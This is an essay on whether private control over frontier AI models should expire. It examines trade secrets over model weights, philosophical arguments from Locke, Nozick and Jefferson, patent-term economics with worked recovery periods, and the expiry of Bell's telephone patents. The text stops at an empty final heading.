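# Time limits on private control over AI

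## What it would mean for control over AI to expire

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, pay for them and decide what happens to them. Their claim to this control resembles an inventor's, because they put up the money, took the risk and did the work. But an inventor's control expires. A US patent lets its holder stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention until 20 years after the holder files the application, under the statute reprinted in *Patent Term*, guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office. After that, anyone may use the invention. No law sets an end date for a developer's control over a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Thirty years from now, the developer may still keep the model private, sell access to it, raise the price or withdraw it. Proposals to make control over AI expire would provide some substitute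 for the missing date.

Control here means the power to build an AI system as one chooses and to decide who uses it, at what price, and whether to share it. A law could end a developer's control without taking away its income, just as a shareholder without votes can receive income from a company without having a say in its decisions.

### What a developer controls

"Control over a model" is shorthand for control over at least five things, which rest on different legal forms.

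| What the developer controls | Main legal form | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | Trade secret | None; protection lasts as long as the secrecy |
| Training methods | Trade secret, sometimes patent | None for a secret; 20 years from filing for a patent |
| Computing capacity | Property, or contract where the developer rents | None for property; the rental period for a contract |
| Terms of access | Contract with each customer | Open-ended, until one side ends it |
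| Votes inside the company | Company charter | None, unless the charter states one |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Copyright expires, but it probably does not cover weights. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that copyright requires a human author, while weights are produced by an automated process. They add that even with a human author, weights would count as functional objects, which copyright does not cover. Courts have not settled the question. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also expects that copyright will not apply, but it cites Henderson and Lemley for this, so it is not independent support.

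The remaining means of control is secrecy. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, finds that no single right covers a whole AI system and places weights, datasets and prompts under trade secret law. Companies rely on secrecy in practice. The law professor Camilla Hrdy, in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), points out that OpenAI released the weights of its open model but kept those of its other ChatGPT models secret.

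The U.S. Code (2021) defines a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. Neither condition involves time, so protection can last indefinitely, as the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Owners also do not have to register trade secrets, so a legislature that wanted to add a time limit would have no filing date from which to count. It would have to pick a starting point, such as the end of training or the first sale of access, and developers would have some room to dispute when it occurred.

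The law's tolerance of trade secrets that never expire is usually justified by the weakness of the right. A patent holder can stop even a rival who arrived at the same invention independently, but WIPO notes that the owner of a trade secret cannot stop that rival, or one who buys the product and works out how it was made. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a law review article, quotes the US Supreme Court's view that trade secrets encourage invention in areas that patents do not cover. The argument from weakness is fair for a secret recipe, which a good cook may eventually reproduce. It is less convincing for a frontier model, because a rival who works out every training method still has to pay for the computing power to use them, and few can.

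Private control over AI has no set term, with one possible exception. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights might fall under the European Union's special right in databases. That right lasts 15 years, though a substantial new investment in the database can start a fresh term. Only people and companies based in the EU can hold it, so the largest US developers would get little from it, and no current restriction on their weights depends on it.

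Developers can patent some training methods or keep them secret, and for a time many chose patents. Calvin and Leung (2020), in *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, found that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook and others were accumulating AI patents while publishing their research and giving away code. The patents served mostly to deter lawsuits from other patent holders, and the openness helped to attract researchers. Hrdy now sees developers moving towards secrecy for algorithms, architecture and training data as well as weights. Such secrets are easy to keep, whereas a patent application becomes public in as little as 18 months, may be rejected as too abstract, and may lead to a patent that is useless against an infringer whose methods nobody can see. She also lists the potentially longer term of protection as an advantage of secrecy. Nobody seems to have measured how far developers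 have moved (Calvin and Leung left trade secrets out because the information is so hard to get), but when a developer keeps a method secret instead of patenting it, its legal protection has no set expiry date.

Chips and data centres are ordinary property, and a developer that does not own enough computing capacity rents the rest. Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, allows a corporation to buy, lease, own and use property, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The same section of the Delaware Code gives a corporation "perpetual succession" unless its founding certificate states a limited life. The corporation can therefore exist indefinitely, and its ownership of chips does not lapse with time, although the chips themselves wear out.

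The terms that customers accept to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models allow the customer's access to end, but they set no time limit on the developer's control. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* run until one side ends them. The customer may leave at any time, and Anthropic may end the agreement for convenience on 30 days' notice. Anthropic may also change its published prices or the terms themselves on 30 days' notice, and may suspend a customer who would become materially more expensive to serve. Customers may not use the service to build a competing product. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individual users, contain a similar ban on using output to develop rival models, and they allow OpenAI to discontinue its services if it gives advance notice and refunds prepaid amounts.

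It is uncertain how far courts would enforce these contracts. Henderson and Lemley observe that the contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so if a user posts a model's output online, a competitor who finds it there is not bound. As of late 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. However, a company that runs the model on its own machines rarely needs to sue, because it can close the user's account.

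Votes inside the company determine who makes all of these decisions. The Delaware Code requires a company with more than one class of shares to set out the classes in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Founders can use the charter to give themselves more votes than their financial stake would. The founders' votes at Anthropic are an example. The charter is also the obvious place to set an end date for such votes, which by default have none.

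### Four choices in a sunset clause

A sunset clause ends a right or power on a set date or after a specified event unless someone renews it. Anyone who drafts one has to decide which right or power ends, what triggers the end, what happens if no one acts, and who takes over.

A law that made control over AI expire would need to specify which kind of control ends, because a developer controls many separate things. It might end the secrecy of a model's weights after some years but leave the company's data centres, contracts and voting rules unchanged. The public would then get an old model while the company went on building new ones. If the law instead ended the founders' extra votes, different people would run the company, but it would keep all its secrets.

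A right to control AI can end on a set date or when a specified event occurs. The first kind of sunset is a fixed term, like that of a patent. The second depends on a trigger event, such as a founder leaving or a model reaching some level of capability. A fixed term is easy to verify, but it ends on the same date whether or not the investor has earned back the outlay or the technology has become important. A trigger can follow those circumstances, but people can dispute whether it has occurred. For example, if control ends when society can no longer do without AI, someone has to apply a test for essential infrastructure, and the developer will have a strong interest in the result.

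Much of the value of a fixed term depends on when it starts and what can pause or extend it. According to the USPTO, patents on US applications filed before June 8, 1995 last for 17 years from the grant or 20 years from the filing, whichever is longer, while patents on later applications last for 20 years from the filing. A slow examination delays the end date if the term runs from the grant, but shortens the holder's time if it runs from the filing. Congress has had to provide adjustments for delays at the patent office and extensions for products that need a regulator's approval.

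An arrangement with a fixed term can either renew or expire when nobody acts. Under OpenAI's terms, a paid ChatGPT subscription renews, and the company charges the customer each period until the customer cancels. A US patent expires early unless its holder pays fees to keep it in force. In the fee schedule that Calvin and Leung reproduce, a large company owed $1,600 after three and a half years, $3,600 after seven and a half and $7,400 after eleven and a half.

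Whether control continues or expires by default determines who has to act. If a developer's control continues until a legislature votes to end it, the developer needs only to prevent a vote, but if control lapses unless the legislature renews it, the developer has to win one. A company with billions at stake will not forget the deadline, but expiry by default would force it to make its case in public while the other side could wait.

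Finally, a sunset must have a successor, meaning the person, body or public that holds control after the sunset takes effect. When a car lease ends, the successor is the leasing company, which gets the car back. When a patent or copyright ends, the successor is the public. Henderson and Lemley give the example of *Steamboat Willie*, an early Mickey Mouse film that Disney once owned and anyone may now copy.

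When private control over information expires, opening the information to everybody is attractive because one person's use of it leaves just as much for the next. This does not work for a data centre, which needs an operator, or for votes, which have to go to other shareholders or to a public body. Model weights can be opened to everybody, but the developer cannot then recall the copies, and in 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no reliable way to stop people from modifying an open model for harmful purposes. Someone who wants control of a dangerous model to expire may therefore prefer a narrower successor, such as a regulator or a licensed group of rivals. They would then need to explain why the successor would use the power better and when its own term would end.

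### The end of a right and the end of power

If a law only ended trade secret protection for a model's weights after ten years, very little would change. The weights would still be on the developer's secured servers, and nobody outside could run the model. A patent can simply lapse because its holder, unlike the owner of a trade secret, had to publish a description of the invention long before the right ended. To work, a time limit on control over weights would have to require the developer to hand them over, and there would have to be someone able to receive them.

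A company can also lose practical control over a model while still claiming a legal right to it. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama, its language model, but gave up once the copies had spread and people began to contest the notices, as Henderson and Lemley recount. Such a leak matters because training costs millions of dollars, while a competitor who gets the finished weights can offer the model to its own customers at negligible extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on protecting weights from theft.

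Proposals for expiry respond to the worry that an early holder's power over AI might become locked in, meaning that ordinary legal, political or market means could no longer remove it. Even a company with 90% of a market is not locked in if a rival can still overtake it, a court can still break it up, or a legislature can still pass a law that it will have to obey. A sunset clause that takes effect after lock-in could not be enforced.

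*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that regulation concentrates on the late stages of an AI system's life, when design choices have already had wide effects that are hard to undo. The paper is concerned more with advanced AI systems themselves, which it calls "de facto centers of power", than with the companies that own them, and effects that are hard to undo fall well short of lock-in. But its point about timing also applies to limits on private control, which are easier to impose before the companies they target are powerful enough to block them.

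At the end of 2026, a few US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the strongest models. The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are Chinese and trail by some months. Many carry few restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models mostly use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A customer cut off by one US developer can go to another, or can run an open-weight model that is somewhat behind but that nobody can take away. The US companies therefore seem to have a strong lead but not lock-in. However, the open alternative depends on its developers choosing to keep publishing, and they could stop with the next model.

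## Why something earned might still be temporary

The main moral claim that developers of frontier models have to control over them is that they earned it by paying for the models and doing the work. Claims of this kind usually go back to the English philosopher John Locke, who argued in his *Second Treatise on Government* (1690) that people come to own previously unowned things by labouring on them. But Locke did not assume that someone's labour on a book made it theirs for good.

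Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government*, describes Locke's objections to perpetual printing rights. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, the Company of Stationers, the guild of printers and booksellers, had a monopoly on the Latin classics, among other works. In a 1694 memorandum against the Act, Locke complained that the Stationers' editions were badly printed and overpriced, and he called a perpetual right to print any book "very unreasonable and injurious to learning". He suggested that people who bought a work from its author might own it for 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. The limit would have applied to investors, since the buyers were booksellers.

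Locke based this limit on complaints about price, quality and scholarship, not on his theory of labour. Deazley doubts that Locke thought copyright existed without a statute. Two of Locke's closest political friends disagreed, holding that the ordinary law already protected a book like any other possession. In the next century, lawyers used the *Second Treatise* to argue against Locke's own view of books. William Blackstone argued in court in 1762 that mental labour gives as good a title to property as bodily labour, and in 1769 a judge relied on the author's mental labour to support perpetual copyright. The memorandum therefore shows that the best-known defender of property earned by labour was comfortable with ending some of it, but it does not prove that such property must end.

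Supporters of expiry therefore need reasons of their own. There are four main ones, and they lead to quite different end dates.

### What others would have found anyway

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defended strong property rights but thought patents should expire. He started from a condition he took from Locke, which he called the Lockean proviso. Under this condition, taking an unowned thing does not create a permanent right to it if other people end up worse off because they can no longer use it. Neither having fewer things left to claim nor facing a new competitor counts as being worse off. An owner can satisfy the proviso by compensating the people who lose out.

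Applied to inventions, the argument goes like this:

1. An inventor may exclude others only if this leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the inventor.
2. At first it leaves nobody worse off, because without the inventor there would be nothing to use.
3. Sooner or later, someone else would have come up with the same invention.
4. From then on, excluding people deprives them of something they would otherwise have had.
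5. So the right to exclude should end at about that time.

The comparison in the first step is hard to make. According to *Theories of Intellectual Property*, a survey of the field, the relevant harms include being poorer than one would have been if nobody could acquire property through labour, and Nozick concedes that this is hard to determine.

The third and fourth steps call for an exception that lets anyone who independently makes the same invention use it. Nozick wants that exception, and he suggests that the later inventor may have to prove independence. But the exception is not enough, because once people know of an invention, few of them try to reinvent it, and those who do cannot easily show that they would have succeeded without knowing of it. He therefore also proposes a time limit, as "a rough rule of thumb" for how long independent discovery would have taken.

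Under Nozick's rule, exclusive rights in AI could last a very short time. Suppose models at two laboratories separately solve the same mathematical problem within days of each other. If the first laboratory somehow held an exclusive right to the result, the rule would end that right almost at once.

For whole models, the lag between the leaders and their followers gives a rough estimate of the term. Even the best open-weight models trail the strongest US models by only some months, so the rule would give a term of months. The estimate is rough because a company can hold back a finished model until a rival releases one, so release dates do not show exactly when each company gained a capability.

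This assumes that the thing to be discovered is a model's ability and not its weights. Becker (1993) observes in *Deserving to Own Intellectual Property* that several people can independently author the same intellectual product, each with an equal claim to originality. This happens often in mathematics and the natural sciences, but not with novels. A model's weights are like a novel, since two laboratories will never arrive at the same billions of numbers through training, while its abilities are more like a theorem. If the rule counted weights, the term would never end. People who depend on AI mostly care what a model can do, so it makes more sense to count abilities.

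Rivals who learn from one another may not be independent. Nozick asks how long discovery would have taken without any knowledge of the invention, whereas AI laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. On a strict reading, a rival that learned anything from the leader does not count as an independent discoverer, so the leader's term of control might stretch to years. But the leader learned from its rivals too, and its model would not exist without what the laboratories learned from one another.

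Under a more workable test, a rival would pass if it had not copied the particular thing the leader claims, regardless of this shared background. In the imagined mathematical case, the second laboratory passes if its model found the solution before the first laboratory published anything. Researchers who post a simpler proof a week after publication do not pass, because they already knew the result. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether the developer of a frontier model copied the leader. If the later developer had to prove its independence, it would have to open its training records to a court or regulator, and it might dislike that more than the leader's exclusive right.

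Nozick thinks patents must end because they stop independent inventors. Trade secrets do not stop them, which is a deeper problem with using this argument against AI developers. The fourth step of the argument fails for secret weights because the developer is not depriving anyone of what they would have found. The argument does apply to patents on training methods, and it might also apply to contracts that forbid customers to build competing models, if these delay discovery.

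The rule would also give its shortest terms where they are least needed. When rivals are a few months behind, customers already have alternatives. If one developer were so far ahead that nobody else would have caught up for 50 years, the rule would let it keep control for 50 years, although people worried about lock-in would generally want shorter terms for longer leads.

### When everyone depends on one owner

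Another of Nozick's examples fits that worry better. He argues that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and that the same applies to someone who owned one water hole among many if all the others later dry up. The owner acquired his fairly and did not cause the drought, but on Nozick's view every title to property carries a proviso that ownership must not leave others worse off than they would be if nobody owned the thing. Whether an owner satisfies the proviso depends on what other people have left, which can change after he acquires the property. If the drought leaves them below that baseline, he can no longer set his own terms.

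Nozick says the owner's right was limited from the start, rather than overridden by the needs of thirsty people. This matters for compensation because, if he is correct, a government that capped the price of the water would not be taking anything the owner had.

The owner still keeps the water hole. He can presumably charge something for the water, and if the other holes filled up again, there would be no reason to keep restricting him. So the example supports limits that depend on a trigger event rather than a fixed term. It also supports rules on price and access better than it supports handing the property to a successor.

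The best reason to think the argument does not carry over to AI comes from the same pages of Nozick. He imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Patients may need the drug badly, but the researcher has not made them worse off, because without him there would be no drug, and they can still get the same chemicals. Nozick adds in a note that the water hole case would be different if the owner's hole had survived because of special precautions he took. An AI developer looks much more like the researcher than like the lucky owner of a water hole, because it deliberately made something that did not exist before.

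One reply is that the researcher's chemicals are easy to obtain, but the advanced chips, large supplies of electricity and experienced engineers needed for a frontier model are scarce. Nozick says that if a person may not take the whole supply of something, he also may not take part of it and buy the rest. A developer that bought most of the world's advanced chips could not use the researcher's defence. But no developer is close to doing so, and several can still afford to train frontier models.

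A better reply is that customers can come to depend on the AI. Suppose that hospitals and tax offices run on one company's AI for twenty years. The people who used to do the work retire, and nobody trains replacements. If the company then withdraws the model, its customers are worse off than if they had never had it, because they can no longer do the work the old way. Unlike the other water holes in the desert, which dried up by accident, the alternatives here disappeared because people stopped using them.

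This reply succeeds only where dependence is very deep. Nozick sets the baseline for comparison so low that he expects an owner to violate the proviso only in something like a catastrophe, and he believes that free markets will not produce violations. A customer who pays too much for AI but is still richer than before AI existed would have no complaint under the proviso, so limiting the price in that case requires a different argument.

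### When effort and risk have been repaid

One argument for expiry starts from a defense investors often give for large returns, which is that they took a risk. On this view, people deserve a reward for useful work and for risking their money, and the size of that reward depends on how much they did and how much they might have lost. Once they have received it, any further control needs another justification. The natural term is then the recovery period, the time an investor needs to earn back an outlay with a normal return, allowing for the risk of failure.

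The reward also need not be control. In a defence of intellectual property, the Acton Institute (2007) reports an objection like this from the philosopher Edwin Hettinger. Borrowing an example from Becker, he argues that parents work hard to raise their children but do not deserve property rights in them. Parents do have a good deal of control over young children, but they are supposed to use it for the child's benefit, and it ends when the child grows up. A developer could likewise deserve a great deal of money without deserving to decide, for decades, who may use its model.

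Becker describes a long-standing puzzle about how far to discount a person's claim to an achievement because social conditions made it possible. The puzzle is acute for frontier models, because developers train them on text written by millions of people and use methods that others published. The Acton Institute answers that everyone who contributed to a product can get their due in a free market, if their due is whatever willing buyers and sellers agree on. That is a poor answer for training data, because most of the people who wrote the text never agreed to anything with a developer.

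Still, the developer's own claim deserves weight. Becker thinks that arguments from desert are especially powerful for intellectual products, because creative work can begin with its author in a way that routine work does not. He also finds that these arguments fit badly with economic ones. The reward an inventor deserves may differ from the reward that would encourage the next inventor, so a term based on one may be wrong for the other.

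The argument that control can end once owners have been rewarded enough runs into trouble when ownership changes hands. Suppose an AI company has repaid its founders a hundred times over, and a pension fund bought shares from them last month at the full market price. The founders have had their reward, partly from the fund's money, but the fund has had nothing yet. It paid that price expecting the company to stay in control, so if control ends because the founders have earned enough, the fund bears the loss. A rule based on sufficient reward would have to specify whose reward counts, and a company whose shares trade every day always has some shareholders who bought only recently.

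### People who never agreed

Jefferson argues in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 6, 1789, that no generation can bind the next, so people who buy a perpetual privilege are buying "what the seller had no right to convey". The same argument would apply to the pension fund.

Jefferson considers it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take its produce without owning it. When a man dies, he argues, his land goes back to society, and his children can inherit it only because the law lets them. He applies the same reasoning to a whole generation. Its members can manage the world as they please while they are alive, but they cannot commit their successors to their debts, laws or the privileges they have granted.

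To find out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson used a French table of ages at death and imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. It would have 348,417 people over 21 at any time, and half of them would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires after that time. He listed "perpetual monopolies in commerce, the arts and sciences" among the things that a legislature could grant only for its own time. On the same principle, he wanted copyrights and patents to last for 19 years instead of 14.

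Jefferson argues that laws should expire even though the living can repeal them, because majorities cannot always get their way. Representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them. A law with a limited duration is therefore "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". This argument does not depend on the mortality table, and it is the most useful part of the letter for AI policy because a developer with a great deal to lose is well placed to block a repeal.

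In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 4, 1790, Madison objected that if nature gives the earth to the living, it does so only in the earth's natural state. The dead made the improvements, and people who benefit from them have an obligation in return, which they can meet only by respecting the wishes of those who made them. The objection is strong for AI because a frontier model is almost all improvement, so later generations would have no natural right to it as they might to land or water.

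But Madison also thought the living should not owe more than the dead had advanced to them. That principle could allow a long period of private control in return for a valuable technology, but it is hard to see how it could justify permanent control.

The 19-year term, which is based on human mortality, fits AI badly. Companies do not die, and the shareholders of an AI developer in 2060 will be living people with their own claims, even if they hold those claims under old laws. The term is also too long if an early leader can become impossible to remove within ten years.

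### The case for leaving control in place

Most property has no end date. A farmer's title to a field does not lapse after 20 years, and neither does a shareholder's stake in a company. A time limit on a developer's control over a model therefore needs a justification.

Land ownership can be permanent partly because two farmers cannot plant different crops in the same field. Somebody has to decide what to plant, so ending one person's ownership only makes room for another owner. Becker points out that intellectual products are different because people can often copy them at negligible cost once they exist. Property rights keep these products scarce on purpose, and that artificial scarcity needs a justification. The comparison with land therefore supports permanent ownership of data centres and company votes, but gives little support for permanent ownership of model weights.

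Madison predicted that if property rights expired on a schedule, violent struggles would break out between people who wanted to revive the old rights and people who wanted to redraw them. Property would lose value as the date approached, people would have less reason to work steadily, and the shrewdest would profit from the uncertainty at everyone else's expense. He was writing about a system in which nearly all laws would lapse unless renewed, which is far more drastic than ending one kind of right on a known date. He also accepted that Jefferson's principle could be useful "in some particular cases". But some of these problems would remain under a time limit on control over AI. Investors would pay less for a model if control over it were due to end, and a developer near the end of its term would have reason to raise prices and neglect maintenance.

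Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) relies on stable property rights to keep the peace between governments. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means systems capable enough to transform the economy and national security. In his model, one or more companies build AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares, including governments that are rivals of the host country. Different classes of shares could carry different voting rights, such as 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share, and the 1,000-vote class could include founder shares. The host government would still regulate the company and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. To make such promises credible, the company could spread its data centres over several countries, and foreign governments might even hold keys that let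 enough of them, acting together, shut the data centres down.

Bostrom argues that property and company law are old and well tested, and may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. Powerful people who own shares would want to protect the company's rights, and a rival country that could buy a stake would have somewhat less reason to race or resort to sabotage. He also thinks ownership would be less unequal than under nationalisation. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Both figures are very high, and the lower one covers shares, not votes, which could be much more concentrated if founders held the shares with 1,000 votes each.

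One version of the model also conflicts with the moral case for private ownership. Bostrom suggests that governments wanting a single company to lead could hold back its competitors, for example by restricting their access to advanced chips. The medical researcher was entitled to set his terms because anyone else could get the same chemicals. A company cannot justify its terms this way if its government keeps chips from its rivals.

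When Bostrom's paper appeared on an online forum, a commenter who had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round objected that the plan seems to legitimise extra influence, or at least enormous returns, for the founders and early investors of AGI companies. The commenter thought these people had made the future more dangerous and found it hard to accept rewarding them. A defender of the model replied that the founders and investors had put in time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating the proceeds afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily.

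Another participant worried that a temporary arrangement would become permanent because the company would grow powerful enough to resist any change. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence, after which governance may need to change fundamentally, but he also wants to make it as difficult and costly as possible for any government to expropriate the company. Those protections would also hinder a government that had good reasons to end the company's control.

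The presumption against confiscation is a good reason not to take control away without warning, but a much weaker reason not to announce an end date in advance. A drug company cannot fairly complain when its patent expires, because it knew the date when it invested. Jefferson similarly argued that a known limit on public debt would put lenders and borrowers "on their guard". People who have already invested in AI companies had no such warning, and some constitutions protect expectations like theirs. A legislature could respect those expectations by applying a time limit only to models trained after the law passed. Since developers now replace their best models within months, the exempt models would soon matter very little. Exempting founders' existing votes would weaken the time limit far more, because votes do not become obsolete.

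## The telephone patents: setting a term and what followed its end

A law that sets an end date in advance needs a specific term, but the moral arguments for expiry could support anything from a few months to several decades. Economists usually analyze the choice using a trade-off that William Nordhaus set out in 1969. A longer patent term makes some inventions profitable that nobody would otherwise have paid to develop, but it also makes the public wait longer to freely use inventions that someone would have developed anyway. The best term is the one at which the harm from another year of exclusive rights would equal the benefit.

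### The time needed to recover an outlay

Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) restate Nordhaus's model in *Patents and Research Investments* as a set of yes-or-no decisions. A firm takes on a project if the profit it can expect during the protected years covers the cost. They let profits grow at the same rate at which investors discount the future, so that discounting drops out. If the yearly profit is constant, discounting stays in, and the firm should invest when

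pπ(1 − e^(−rT))/r ≥ C

C is the firm's initial outlay. The project succeeds with probability p. If it does, it earns a profit of π a year for T years, the length of the term, and nothing afterwards. The discount rate r is the yearly return investors could get elsewhere, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The expression (1 − e^(−rT))/r is today's value of one dollar a year for T years. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar a year for 20 years is worth $8.65 now, and a dollar a year forever is worth only $10. The shortest T that satisfies the condition is the recovery period.

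Suppose an AI developer spends $100 billion on a model and its investors discount future profits at 10% a year. The time needed to recover the investment then depends on the yearly profit and the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Profit of $30 billion a year | Profit of $60 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 4.1 years | 1.8 years |
| One in two | 11 years | 4.1 years |
| One in four | No term is long enough | 11 years |

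If success is certain and profits are $30 billion a year, the developer needs 4.1 years of control to justify its $100 billion outlay. Collecting $100 billion takes three years and four months, but the developer needs longer because later profits are worth less. If the odds of success are even, the period rises to 11 years, since the profits from each success must also cover the cost of a failure. If the odds are one in four, no term could justify the outlay, because even permanent control would be worth $300 billion if the project succeeded, or $75 billion on average.

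These figures give little support for permanent control. For the model that earns $30 billion a year, a 20-year term is long enough if the chance of success is at least 39%. Making control permanent lowers that threshold only to about 33%. Profits more than 20 years away hardly affect a decision today, although they could matter a great deal to the customers who pay them.

The formula uses the odds that investors faced when they put up the money. A legislature that sets the term after a developer has succeeded may treat the success as having been certain and choose four years, when investors who faced even odds needed 11 years. Setting the term beforehand removes that temptation, but the legislature still has to guess the odds.

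*A Word on Optimal Patent Life* (Arditti, 1966) proposed giving each invention its own patent term, just long enough to make the research worthwhile. This would avoid years of unnecessary monopoly, but someone would have to estimate the cost, chance of success and profit of every project. The developer knows these best and would have reason to exaggerate the cost and understate the chance of success. A single term is easier to run, though it will be too long for some models and too short for others.

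A very short term can also delay the date when an invention becomes free to use. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* objects that Nordhaus held the date of invention fixed, whereas a longer term may lead firms to start earlier. For example, if firms would make an invention in 2040 under a five-year term but in 2034 under a ten-year term, the longer right would expire in 2044 instead of 2045, and people would have the invention six years sooner. Up to some minimum length, then, extending the term involves no trade-off.

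### Larger markets and longer odds

Boldrin and Levine (2006) argue in *Growth and Intellectual Property* that exclusive rights should become shorter as markets grow. Part of the reason is that a developer recovers its outlay sooner when yearly profits are higher. In the invented example, if the yearly profit doubles and nothing else changes, recovery takes less than half the time.

But a legislature sets one term for many inventions, and their argument concerns all of them together. In a larger market, ideas that were already profitable get more protection than they need. Shortening the term releases those ideas to the public sooner but loses some that were barely profitable. This is worthwhile if the barely profitable ideas add little to the total value.

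Boldrin and Levine examined the revenues of at least 1,200 works of fiction from each of four months, and estimates of the value of German patents in four industries. In both cases, as the return needed to make an idea worthwhile fell, the extra ideas generally added less and less to total revenue. The history of US patents fits this pattern. Between 1890 and 1980 the population grew by 1.4% a year but patents per person grew by only 0.1%, so a much larger market did not bring many more inventions per person. Research spending by companies and universities fits less well. It grew so fast between 1963 and 2002 that, on this measure, Boldrin and Levine could not rule out that the best term stays the same or lengthens as markets grow.

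Boldrin and Levine criticize patents in general, but here they used a standard model in which patents benefit society. They also allow an exception for inventions that only make an existing machine slightly cheaper to run. One firm's control of such an invention causes almost no loss, so a larger market is no reason to shorten its protection.

The most important reply to them is that they assume the chance of success does not depend on the size of the return, which may be truer of novels than of frontier models. A developer that builds a much larger model may stand to earn more but be less likely to succeed. If the yearly profit doubles from $30 billion to $60 billion while the chance of success falls from one in two to one in four, the recovery period stays at 11 years. Costs may also rise with the market, as developers compete for the same chips and researchers. If the outlay doubles along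 with the profit, a project that is certain to succeed still takes 4.1 years to recover its costs. A bigger market for AI justifies a shorter term only if the growth in profits more than offsets the higher costs and the lower chance of success.

Nobody knows how much investment a shorter term would discourage. After nearly half a century of research on Nordhaus's question, Budish and colleagues found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on it. Studies of stronger patent laws in Japan and dozens of other countries detected no increase in domestic research, but a company that sells worldwide has little reason to respond to the law of one small market. Another study found that a 114-day extension of the term was associated with 21% more patent filings, but much of the increase may have come from applicants changing when they filed. Budish and colleagues' own rough calculation from cancer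 drug trials suggests that an extra year of protection raises research investment by 7 to 24%. That estimate holds only if companies prefer shorter trials solely because these leave more of the patent term, which the researchers call a very strong assumption.

The formula also assumes that profit stops when the exclusive right ends, but profit often continues. Scherer (2015) cites a survey by Edwin Mansfield in which companies said they would have given up only about 14% of their inventions if patents had been unavailable. For the rest, other advantages, such as being first to market, were enough. Those advantages make a time limit less frightening for investors, but they can also keep an owner in power after the limit takes effect, as they eventually did for the owners of the telephone patents.

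### Competition after the patents expired

The US government issued Alexander Graham Bell's two basic telephone patents in 1876 and 1877, each for 17 years. Mises Wire, a free-market publication, dates their expiry to March 1893 and January 1894. *The Telephone War* (Mueller, 1989) reports that until then, courts interpreted Bell's rights so broadly that nobody else could legally make a telephone. The Boston investors who owned the patents also reached an agreement in 1879 with their strongest potential rival, the telegraph company Western Union. According to *Telephomania* (2014), Western Union agreed to stay out of telephones and the investors agreed to stay out of telegraphy. The investors' company, American Bell, headed the Bell System until AT&T took over that role in 1899.

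Under the patents, Bell charged high prices and served mainly businesses and well-off households in large cities, as Gabel and Weiman (1998) explain in *Historical Perspectives on Competition and Interconnection Between Local Exchange Companies*. After 1894, thousands of new companies entered the market. These "independents" began in small towns and farming areas that Bell had neglected, then moved into the cities.

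At the start of 1894 the United States had 266,000 telephones, and Bell operated 89% of them, according to purplemotes' *early U.S. telephone competition*, a blog post on the industry's statistics. By the start of 1908 the country had 6.1 million telephones, and Bell's share was 50%. Bell's own network grew about thirteenfold even as the company lost its monopoly.

Gabel and Weiman calculate that the number of telephones per person grew by 9.7% a year in the last decade of the monopoly and by 23.7% a year from 1894 to 1907. The average price of Bell's local service fell from over $70 a year in 1894 to about $31 in 1910. Bell's local companies also reported much lower costs, but almost half of that saving came from lower rent on equipment they leased from their parent company. The cheapest yearly rates fell most for households.

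| Average minimum yearly rate | Business | Household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bell, 1894 | $68.10 | $56.00 |
| Bell, 1909, where it had no local rival | $36.00 | $23.75 |
| Bell, 1909, where it had a local rival | $41.25 | $22.80 |
| Independents, 1909, where they competed with Bell | $37.15 | $23.25 |

In 1909, Bell charged households almost the same whether or not it had a local rival, and it charged businesses less where it had none. In its annual report for that year, AT&T used a similar comparison between groups of cities to argue that competition had no effect on Bell's revenue and "was of no benefit to the public". This argument is weak because a company can also cut prices to keep a rival out. Bell's New York company did this in 1894, when it introduced a cheaper service with a limited number of calls and cut the lowest yearly charge from $240 to $150. purplemotes adds that AT&T compared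 only cities that already had telephones in 1894, which leaves out all the places that first got service during the competition.

Bell's newer patents evidently did not keep rivals out. One of them, on a transmitter by Emile Berliner, dated from 1891 and would have run until 1908 on a 17-year term, but Bell lost nearly half of the market before then.

### How Bell regained control

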